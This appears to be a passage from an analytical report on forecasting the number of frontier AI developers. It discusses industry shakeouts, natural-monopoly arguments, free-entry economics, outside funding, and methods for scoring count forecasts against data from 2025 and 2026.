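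Many firms can enter an industry shortly before a shakeout, when the number of firms falls sharply. According to *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, the United States had 157 makers of car tyres in 1917, and another 249 firms entered over the next five years, before a shakeout began. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* points to the Banbury mixer, a machine invented in 1916, as the cause, and finds that car sales don't explain the shakeout. The 40 or more research-led AI companies founded in the past three years are therefore weak evidence that many developers will survive.

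Economists disagree about the causes. *Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006) lists several, including one from Klepper that resembles the situation in AI. He argues that large firms do more research because they can spread its cost over more sales, so they improve faster and drive out smaller rivals. A training run likewise costs the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

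Jovanovic and Tse prefer another explanation, that firms tend to leave when their equipment needs replacing. American airlines that left the industry had aircraft that were 17 years old on average, compared with about 10 years for those that stayed. Their model predicts that firms replace equipment sooner when technology improves faster. With invented inputs of a 10% interest rate, yearly running costs of 20% of the purchase price and technology that improves at 30% a year, a firm replaces its equipment after 4.7 years. If technology improves at 60% a year, the firm replaces it after 3.0 years. If AI developers bought most of their chips in the same few years, several of them could have to decide whether to reinvest or leave at about the same time.

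Among the eight products for which Jovanovic and Tse had price data from before the shakeout, the shakeout tended to come sooner where prices fell faster. The price of AI has fallen much faster than the price of any of those eight, so the number of AI developers might peak in less than 25 years. But eight manufactured products are a poor basis for predicting a date for a service, especially one whose price decline is so far outside their range.

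The AI record is too short to show which stage the industry is in. The number of developers within a year of the leader was nine in both 2025 and 2026, which might be a plateau or a pause in growth.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market at a lower total cost than two or more firms. If C(Q) is the cost of producing an amount Q, the condition is

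C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded that the market might support only one producer of leading models, or a few. It argued that average cost falls as the number of users rises, because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap, and that one company can build models for several uses more cheaply than separate companies could. It also cited the advantage of early developers and the scarcity of talent, data and computing power. RAND, an American research institute, examined the same question in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024).

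GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model when Korinek and Vipra wrote the first version of *Concentrating Intelligence*. The revised version (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes fierce competition. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, which ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Six months later, only nine had passed it on Epoch AI's index, partly because the index measures test results, while the votes measure which answers people prefer. The leading models on LMSYS were also close together, and users would prefer the top model's answer to the fourth-ranked model's about 58% of the time. Korinek and Vipra still expected economies of scale to favour concentration later.

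In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj doubt that patents or secrecy will keep competitors out for long. They still expect the market to concentrate because established firms control the complementary assets that a developer needs besides the model, such as computing power, private data and the systems for serving a model to customers. Newcomers would then build applications on other companies' models, much as app developers depend on the owners of smartphone platforms.

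Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, reject the case for concentration. Their reply rests on these claims:

- Returns to scale diminish. Capability rises so slowly with training compute that a follower can offer a model almost as good as the leader's for much less money.
- Training a given capability gets cheaper, with the cost halving about every eight months, so a leader has little time to charge high prices before followers arrive.
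- User data matters less than it did. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, which depends on well-designed practice problems more than on records of what users typed.
- Models differ in style and strengths, so some customers will pay for more than one.
- Training costs are small compared with the market. Goldstein and Salib compare a rough $1 billion for training GPT-5 and $5 billion for serving users with revenue of over $10 billion.

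On the figures in the last comparison, AI is a natural monopoly in the strict sense, because one company can serve the whole market for less than two or more could. One company would spend $1 billion on training and $5 billion on serving users, or $6 billion in total. Two companies sharing the same users would each have to train a model, so together they would spend $7 billion, and five would spend $10 billion.

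Goldstein and Salib object that high fixed costs alone don't determine how many firms a market can support, because when one firm's factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one. The analogy is weak for AI because a company that runs out of capacity can copy its finished model onto more rented chips, while a competitor would have to train a model first.

A natural monopoly can still have several profitable firms. The invented market with S at 100 and F at 4 also meets the strict definition, and it supports five firms. The definition concerns how to supply customers at the lowest total cost, which doesn't directly determine how many developers can cover their costs. Goldstein and Salib are right to look at the ratio of fixed costs to demand to answer that second question.

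But they probably understate the fixed cost. OpenAI would earn billions of dollars a year if its only expenses were those in their comparison. They acknowledge that leading AI companies instead lose a lot of money, which they attribute mainly to investment in research, development and growth. Research is the kind of cost that rises in Sutton's theory. With S at $13 billion, OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025, and F at $1 billion, the free-entry equation gives three developers. If research and failed experiments raise F to $5 billion, it gives one. Both results are only illustrations, because S leaves out other companies' sales and the $5 billion is invented.

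How much diminishing returns matter also depends on the customer's task. A customer with easy tasks may not notice the gain that Mertens and colleagues measured from ten times more compute, but a customer who wants an AI system to complete a long task without mistakes will notice it.

The two sides agree more about the number of leading developers than their conclusions suggest. Vipra and Korinek expect one or a few producers of the most capable models. Goldstein and Salib count roughly four firms at the very front and think this level of concentration may be close to ideal, since some market power rewards innovation. They disagree mainly about whether the followers matter, which is partly a disagreement about where to draw the moving threshold.

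### How the arguments fit the evidence from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's revenue passed $25 billion a year in March 2026, according to a report that Goldstein and Salib cite, nearly twice what the company had expected for all of 2025. Yet the only developers within six months of the best model in May 2026 were the five that had frontier-scale compute in mid-2025. Sutton's theory would predict this combination of a much larger market and no additional leaders, though one year is a short test.

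Revenue is also far more unequal than the free-entry equation assumes, with China's six leading AI firms earning only a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic on Epoch AI's figures. The equation extends easily to unequal firms. In Cournot competition, a developer with market share s has a margin of s, so

profit before fixed costs = s² × S

If those eight companies made up the whole market, the average Chinese firm would have a share of about 1.5%. In a hypothetical $100 billion market, it would earn $23 million to cover research and training. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, so that might pay for a few such runs, but not for a frontier research programme. Four Chinese developers are within a year of the leader, so they must have other sources of money or higher margins than the model predicts, and both are likely. Epoch AI lists cloud services and advertising among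 the ways Chinese firms profit from AI indirectly, and many of their customers are in a separate domestic market.

This inequality weakens the claim that followers quickly turn the leaders' products into cheap commodities. If they did, customers should have moved most of their spending to models that are nearly as good. But revenue understates the followers' influence, because people who download an open-weight model pay its developer nothing.

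Prices are harder to interpret. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for GPT-5, its better successor. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, not January as they state, so the price fell eightfold in about four months. Korinek and Vipra report that the cost of the same amount of output from OpenAI's GPT-4 models fell by 92% in under 20 months. Falling prices alone don't prove competition, and profit margins would be better evidence, because a monopolist whose costs fall will usually cut its prices too.

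Available evidence on margins suggests intense competition. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra noted reports that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and described the market as close to Bertrand competition. In the short run, such low prices benefit customers and show that no developer has monopoly power. But if they persisted, the free-entry calculation implies that very few developers could recover their training costs, which is a reason to expect fewer developers later.

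The same problem affects a scenario that Goldstein and Salib describe for 2045, in which four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion but a profit margin of only 1%, because prices barely exceed the cost of running the models. Each company would then have about $100 billion a year for all its training and research. Anthropic's compute spending alone had reached a yearly rate of close to $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, although part of that pays for serving customers.

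That is about 90 times what Anthropic spent on compute in 2023, and the largest cloud companies have also increased their capital spending quickly. Sutton's theory predicts that spending will escalate as the market grows, but these figures don't isolate that escalation because they also include the variable cost of chips to serve more customers. To test the theory properly, a forecaster would need to know how much each developer spends on research and training alone.

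xAI showed that a newcomer can reach the frontier when it had a model in the top three on the LMSYS ranking within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as proof that anyone willing to spend enough can compete. The amount needed has since risen to tens of billions of dollars, unless the newcomer can rent a large enough system.

Control of computing power has not shut out every newcomer, though Azoulay and colleagues feared it would. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from xAI, a direct competitor. An owner of chips may earn more by renting them to a rival than by withholding them. But a start-up that rents chips is still vulnerable if the owner can end the lease at short notice.

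Mergers have so far changed who owns the developers more than how many there are. SpaceX had no frontier model before xAI became part of it, and Google already owned both laboratories it merged in 2023. Inflection came closer to a shakeout when it lost most of its staff to Microsoft. Microsoft and Mistral fell more than a year behind the leader without closing or being taken over, so a count of closures or acquisitions would have missed them.

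### Developers that don't depend on sales

The free-entry equation assumes that each developer must cover its costs from the sale of AI services. Many don't have to. If each developer has outside income B to spend on its models, it needs to earn only F − B from customers, and the equation becomes

N = √(S / (F − B))

If S is 100 and F is 16, two developers can survive without outside income, and five can survive if each has 12 units of outside income (B). If B is as large as F, sales don't limit the number of developers.

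Parent companies provide much of this income. Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising revenue, and Alibaba with revenue from its other businesses. A model may also increase the parent's profits elsewhere. Korinek and Vipra point out that Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, helped people make content for Meta's social networks. A parent can keep a developer going through years of losses, but it can also close a project that still has customers if it finds a better use for the money.

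Governments may pay for a developer for security or prestige. Goldstein and Salib doubt that public money would help much, since private investment is already enormous and skilled researchers are scarce. State support also may not increase the number of developers. Suppose two developers without outside income share the invented market with S at 100 and F at 16. Each earns 25, which covers its costs. If a subsidised developer enters, each of the three earns about 11, and the two without a subsidy lose money. One of them leaves, and the number returns to two. A forecaster who added every national AI project to the existing total could therefore overestimate the number of developers.

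Investors can sustain developers that lose money today, because the investors are buying a share of a future market. In February 2026, according to reports cited by Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI announced a funding round of $110 billion, more than four times its yearly revenue at the time, and Anthropic announced one of $30 billion. Suppose that sales are 100 today and that staying at the frontier costs each developer 16. If investors expect sales to reach 400, they will fund five developers. If they decide that sales will stay at 100, they will fund only two, even though customers are spending as much as before.

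OpenAI also shows that founders may care about more than profit. It began as a non-profit in 2015 and for years limited what investors could earn. A mission-driven organisation might stay at the frontier after an ordinary company would have left, if someone keeps funding it.

Specialised products can make room for more developers by splitting the market. A market of 400 with a fixed cost of 16 supports five general-purpose developers. If customers in four equal fields insisted on models made for their own field, each field would be a market of 100 and support two developers, for a total of eight. If the fixed cost of a specialised model were only 4, each field would support five developers, for a total of 20. But those cheaper models might not be capable enough across fields to count as frontier models. General-purpose developers can also enter all four fields with one model, which is the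 advantage that Vipra and Korinek describe. *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* argues that a new part of the tyre market created openings for entrants but also encouraged innovation that strengthened the leading firms and made the shakeout worse.

Releasing a model's weights has opposite effects on its developer and on everyone else. Giving a model away can be the best way for a company that is behind to attract users. Korinek and Vipra say this was true of Meta in February 2023, when its first Llama model was clearly below the frontier. Azoulay and colleagues thought a single large technology company with this strategy might be the best hope of preventing an oligopoly, but questioned how long Meta would continue it. By spring 2026, Meta was keeping its strongest model closed, and much smaller Chinese companies had the best open-weight models.

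Customers will pay less for a model when a free one is at least as good. Suppose half of the spending in the market of 400, with a fixed cost of 16, comes from customers who would be satisfied with a free model. S then falls to 200, and sales support three developers instead of five. The company that gives its model away might remain as a fourth developer, funded by its other businesses.

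## How well have forecasts of the count been tested?

Nobody appears to have tested any of the models of entry described so far on AI developers. However, Epoch AI and Kumar and Manning both checked their forecasts of how many AI models there would be against past data, and the first date for which both made forecasts has now passed.

### What a fair test needs

The definition has to stay the same between the forecast and the outcome. In April 2025, Epoch AI called a model a frontier model if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. By September, it was using the top ten, so an April forecast of the number of frontier models would have faced a looser rule. The forecaster should also say which edition of the data will be used to judge the forecast, because later editions add models and revise old estimates.

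Testing a forecast requires an outcome from after it was made, because a model can match the years its author studied while building it and still get the next year wrong.

A forecast should also be more accurate than a simple rule, such as "the same number as last year". The table shows two simple rules applied to the counts of developers at the end of May.

| Count | Actual | Same number as a year earlier | Same increase as the year before |
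|---|---|---|---|
| Has matched GPT-4, 2025 | 9 | 3 | |
| Has matched GPT-4, 2026 | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| Within a year of the leader, 2025 | 9 | 3 | |
| Within a year of the leader, 2026 | 9 | 9 | 15 |

For the moving threshold, the "no change" rule was exactly right in 2026 but off by six in 2025. For the fixed threshold in 2026, one of the two rules was three too high and the other was three too low.

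Finally, a good forecast of a count gives a probability for each possible number, and the score should use all of them. The ranked probability score does this:

score = Σ (F(k) − H(k))²

The sum runs over every possible count k. F(k) is the forecast probability that the count will be k or lower, and H(k) is 1 if the actual count was k or lower and 0 if it was higher. A perfect forecast scores zero.

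In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance of eight developers, 50% of nine, 20% of ten and 10% of eleven. The actual number turns out to be ten.

| k | F(k) | H(k) | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 0.54 |

For a forecast of a single number, the score equals the size of the error, so a rival who forecast exactly nine scores 1 and loses. If the actual number had been nine, the rival would have scored 0 and the forecaster 0.14. On average, forecasters score best by stating the probabilities they believe, so they gain nothing by making their intervals artificially wide or narrow.

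The logarithmic score, another common rule, uses only the probability given to the number that occurred. It would give the rival an infinite penalty for ruling out ten, which is harsh when the count itself may be off by one.

### Two checks against past years

Kumar and Manning tested their model by retrodiction, running it over past years and comparing its output with what had happened. Every observed value for 2020 to 2023 fell within the model's 90% interval, although some were near the edge.

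This is weak evidence. Kumar and Manning based their input ranges on data from years that overlap with the test period, so the test was not fully independent. The intervals are also so wide that actual counts will rarely fall outside them. By the simplified formula for their method, the assumed range for the largest-model share allows about 5 to 46 models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run.

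Four years also give the forecast few chances to fail. If the years were independent and the intervals exactly right, all four values for a given threshold would fall inside their intervals 66% of the time. If the intervals really held only 75% of outcomes, that would still happen 32% of the time. Adding thresholds helps less than it seems to, because one unusually large training run affects the counts at several of them.

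Epoch AI ran a stricter check called a back-test, which fits the forecasting model only to data from before the year it predicts. With data up to 2022, the forecast for the number of new AI models in 2024 was off by an average of 5 across the four highest compute thresholds. With data up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5.

Those errors are for a single year, so they can't be compared directly with the forecast of 235 models by 2030, which is a running total. If the forecasting model were off by five in the same direction every year, the total would be off by 25 after five years. The average error also combines high thresholds, which few models pass, with lower ones, where an error of five matters less. Epoch AI doesn't compare its errors with those of a simple alternative method.

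The back-test used a simplified version of the model that extrapolated the trend in training compute directly, whereas the full forecast derives that trend from investment, hardware and the length of training runs. The test therefore provides little evidence about the investment assumptions that help to separate Epoch AI's conservative scenario from its aggressive one. Both versions of the test also make predictions for the same year, 2024, and Epoch AI ran them in early 2025, when its data for that year were probably still incomplete.

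### What happened by the end of 2025

Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 7 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 11. Epoch AI's median for the start of 2026, effectively the same date, was about 10.

Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published a total for that date, but its data include at least a few models above the threshold. By mid-2025, it had listed Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Its revised estimate puts GPT-4.5 above the threshold too, and it estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That makes four models, or three if xAI made Grok 4 by training Grok-3 further, since Epoch AI's forecast counts such pairs as one model.

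The count of four models is within Kumar and Manning's interval and less than half of Epoch AI's median. However, only one of the four, Grok 4, came out after both forecasts. Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 were already out when Kumar and Manning published theirs in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4 came out shortly before Epoch AI published its own.

The true total could be much higher than four, because developers rarely disclose training compute. The table shows the error of each median for three possible totals. "No change" means a count of zero, because Epoch AI's data contain no model above 10^26 FLOP before 2025.

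| Possible true total | Kumar and Manning (7) | Epoch AI (10) | No change (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 | 5 | 2 | 12 |

If only the four identified models passed the threshold, Epoch AI's median forecast was less accurate than a forecast that none would. If nine or more passed, it was more accurate than Kumar and Manning's. The available data aren't enough to tell which case is true.

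### The size of the largest run in 2026

Epoch AI forecasts that there will be about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. No full count exists to compare with this forecast, but the size of the largest training run gives a partial check.

The largest known training run has grown more slowly than projected. In 2024, Rahman and colleagues calculated that if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and 10^27 by 2026. The first known model above 10^26, Grok-3, came out in February 2025. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3, it would have passed 10^27 in about August 2025 and reached about 4 × 10^27 by July 2026.

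Lack of hardware can't explain this. In December 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, they could carry out 10^26 operations in about 40 hours. xAI, the smallest of the five developers for which Epoch AI has estimates, could have done it in under five days.

The developers may have trained larger models without disclosing the compute. In that case the forecasts could be right, but no one outside the companies could confirm it. Or they may have used their chips for something else. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies spent a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long and expensive run. They also had little encouragement to train on a larger scale after Grok 4, which evaluators didn't find markedly better than smaller models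 such as GPT-5. If this is the main reason, the forecasts were too high because they assumed that the largest run would keep growing with the money available.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question on whether a 10^27 FLOP model will be trained before June 2027, will directly test the assumed growth of the largest training run. Epoch AI's median scenario had such models appearing in early 2026, about a year after the first model above 10^26 FLOP. A "no" would count against that assumption, but neither answer would show how many models or developers were close behind the largest run.

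### Late data and undisclosed compute

Reporting delays mainly affect smaller models, which may take years to get the 1,000 citations that would put them on Epoch AI's notable list. The largest models usually qualify at once because they cost so much. Epoch AI found that the number of notable models with known compute had fallen slightly since 2021, but the decline began sooner in a copy of the database from a year earlier. At least part of the apparent fall is therefore due to models that will be added later.

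Reporting delays affect the forecasts as well as the outcomes. Epoch AI's aggressive scenario attributes the whole decline to these delays, so it extends the 25% annual growth seen up to 2021. The median scenario uses 18%.

Undisclosed compute is a bigger problem near the frontier. Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023. Of the 33 models it placed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, eight have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included these eight, among them OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because of their performance and their developers' resources. That evidence was enough to place them above 10^25 FLOP, but not to determine whether they were above 10^26.

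Even when a model has a compute estimate, counting it as simply above or below the 10^26 FLOP threshold hides the uncertainty. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold. Estimates of compute inferred from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If those errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^26 has about a 66% chance of being above the threshold, and a model estimated at 6 × 10^25 has about a 30% chance. If there were ten models estimated at 6 × 10^25, an ordinary count would put none of them above the threshold, although the expected number is about three.

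A fairer test would combine these chances across all candidate models into a probability distribution for the actual count. It would then score the forecast against each possible count and weight each score by that count's probability. The result would be less decisive than an ordinary score, but it would depend less on any single revised estimate, such as the one for GPT-4.5.

### Could capability scores replace compute?

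A large advantage of capability scores is that outsiders can test a model without the developer's cooperation. Forecasts of them can also be checked quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts of test results with the outcomes. The median forecast was about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. It was fairly close for two tests of computer use and programming.

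Forecasters did worse on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. Some had not extrapolated past results, and many seem to have expected companies to be more reluctant to report high scores than they were. Forecasting the number of models also requires predicting what developers will disclose as well as what they will train.

Test scores can't be used in place of compute to test the existing forecasts. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, though it used roughly a fifth of the compute. A score threshold meant to represent 10^26 FLOP would therefore include some models that used far less, and more of them each year as algorithms improve. Epoch AI declined to infer compute from test scores for reasoning models or for Gemini 2.0 Pro when it compiled its mid-2025 list, because reasoning models use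 extra compute when they answer and Gemini 2.0 Pro came out later than the models used to calibrate the method.

A new forecast could use capability from the start, which would usually be better for counting developers, but it would still need a rule for close cases. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with an interval that mostly overlaps. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so an error of three points shifts a model's position relative to the leader by about two and a half months. If the cutoff is one year behind the leader, an error that size can decide whether a developer is counted, as it did for MiniMax and DeepSeek in May 2026.

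The index also changes. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch in November 2026 to a new statistical method meant to give better estimates of uncertainty. Anyone who had forecast on the old index would need to keep running the old method or agree in advance how to convert the scores.

### The Metaculus question on frontier labs

In May 2023, Metaculus opened a question on how many frontier AI labs there would be on 31 December 2025. Manifold listed four such labs for a date a few weeks before the question opened.

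Forecasters expected modest growth. In September 2025, 52 forecasters gave an estimate of 5.56 labs, with a range of 4.2 to 7.7. By about November, 67 people had answered the question by dschwarz and colleagues, and the estimate was 6, with a range on Metaculus of 4.64 to 8.06. Metaculus ranges normally cover the middle half of the forecast, so forecasters left about a 25% chance of more than eight labs. A parallel market on Manifold was at 6.5.

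Two related questions suggest that the list had already grown by then. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) resolved "yes" in September 2023, and *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved "yes" in May 2024. The first question also covered China, so if both used the same definition of a frontier lab, the lab that settled the first was probably outside China. Each question would then add a lab to the original four, making at least six by May 2024, unless some had already dropped out.

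An estimate of about six for the end of 2025 would then mean that forecasters expected hardly any net growth over the next year and a half, even though xAI had since passed 10^26 FLOP. They may have expected some labs to stop qualifying as the required compute rose, or they may have read the definition more strictly.

The forecast of six can't be scored yet because no confirmed resolution is available. Six would be a good forecast judged against the five companies that had frontier-scale compute in mid-2025, but it would be well short if the definition had covered all nine developers that were within a year of the leader in May 2025. The official answer depends on the question's compute rule, and these two counts differ by more than the whole range that forecasters gave.

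Even a perfect result would be a single observation. Most of the forecasters joined late. An earlier copy of the question shows an estimate of 6.09 from 32 people, fewer than half the later number of forecasters, and anyone who joined in autumn 2025 was forecasting only a few months ahead. A fair assessment would score the 2023 forecasts separately from those made just before the deadline.

### What would test the models of entry?

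Each of the main models of entry would need different data.

| Model | Data needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Bass | Date on which each developer reached each of several fixed levels, and a ceiling set in advance | Early arrivals contain little information about the ceiling |
| Branching process | Founders' previous employers, founding and exit dates, and all failures | Most new companies haven't had time to succeed or fail |
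| Free entry | Sales, research and training costs, and outside income for each year | Companies rarely separate research costs from the cost of serving customers |

A forecaster could test the Bass model by fitting it to one level of capability and using it to predict how developers reach the next. A simple baseline would assume that the lags stay the same between levels. For the second, fifth and tenth developers to reach o1-preview's level, predictions based on the GPT-4 lags would have been eight or nine months too late. Predictions for o1 based on the o1-preview lags would have been wrong by three months at most.

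That second result is less impressive than it looks. Meta became the tenth developer at both of those levels, and the fifth at GPT-5's, when it released Muse Spark in April 2026. If Meta had waited six months, several of the dates used to test the model could have moved together, so levels that developers reach within a few months of each other are not independent tests.

The branching process will take the longest to test. FutureSearch's median dates for the newest companies to reach the frontier run from 2031 to 2039. Before then, a forecaster could check intermediate predictions, such as how many new companies form each year and how many come from each parent. Doing so would test the birth rate but not the chance of success, which is the least certain part of the forecast.

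The free-entry model could be tested sooner, provided the forecaster sets the cost estimates before looking at the number of developers. Otherwise, the forecaster could easily choose a fixed cost that gives the right answer. Starting from nine developers, the earlier growth rates imply about 11 after one year if frontier costs grow slowly and about 8 if they grow fast. A count accurate to within one developer would be just precise enough to distinguish these predictions, but only if the cost data were good enough to determine which one applied. Comparing separate markets, such as general language models and video generation, would provide more evidence than waiting for one market to change.

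We can't use the existing record to choose between the models because all of them can reproduce it. The next table uses invented inputs that make each model give nine developers. The Bass model includes dropout, with a ceiling of 20, p of 0.02, q of 0.5 and a dropout rate of 30% a year. The branching process currently has no successful spin-offs, and each year a third of developers leave and three outsiders arrive. In the free-entry model, the market is 81 times the fixed cost.

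| Model | Now | Two years after customer spending doubles | Two years after independent entry stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bass with dropout | 9 | 9 | 8.6 |
| Branching process with outsiders | 9 | 9 | 4.6 |
| Free entry | 9 | 12 | 9 |

The models describe the present in the same way but make different predictions about what follows a change. To distinguish between the models, a forecaster would have to observe several such changes while other conditions stayed fairly stable. But AI spending, chip supply and training costs have all been rising at once. The nuclear proliferation models did not predict new cases well, even with decades of data from many countries.

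Forecasts for individual organisations, such as those on the candidate list suggested earlier, would provide evidence faster than forecasts of the total. With 30 candidates, a forecaster gets 30 outcomes to score after a year, and can see whether the mistakes were about newcomers, Chinese developers or companies that fell behind. The outcomes would not be independent, so the forecaster would still need several years of results.
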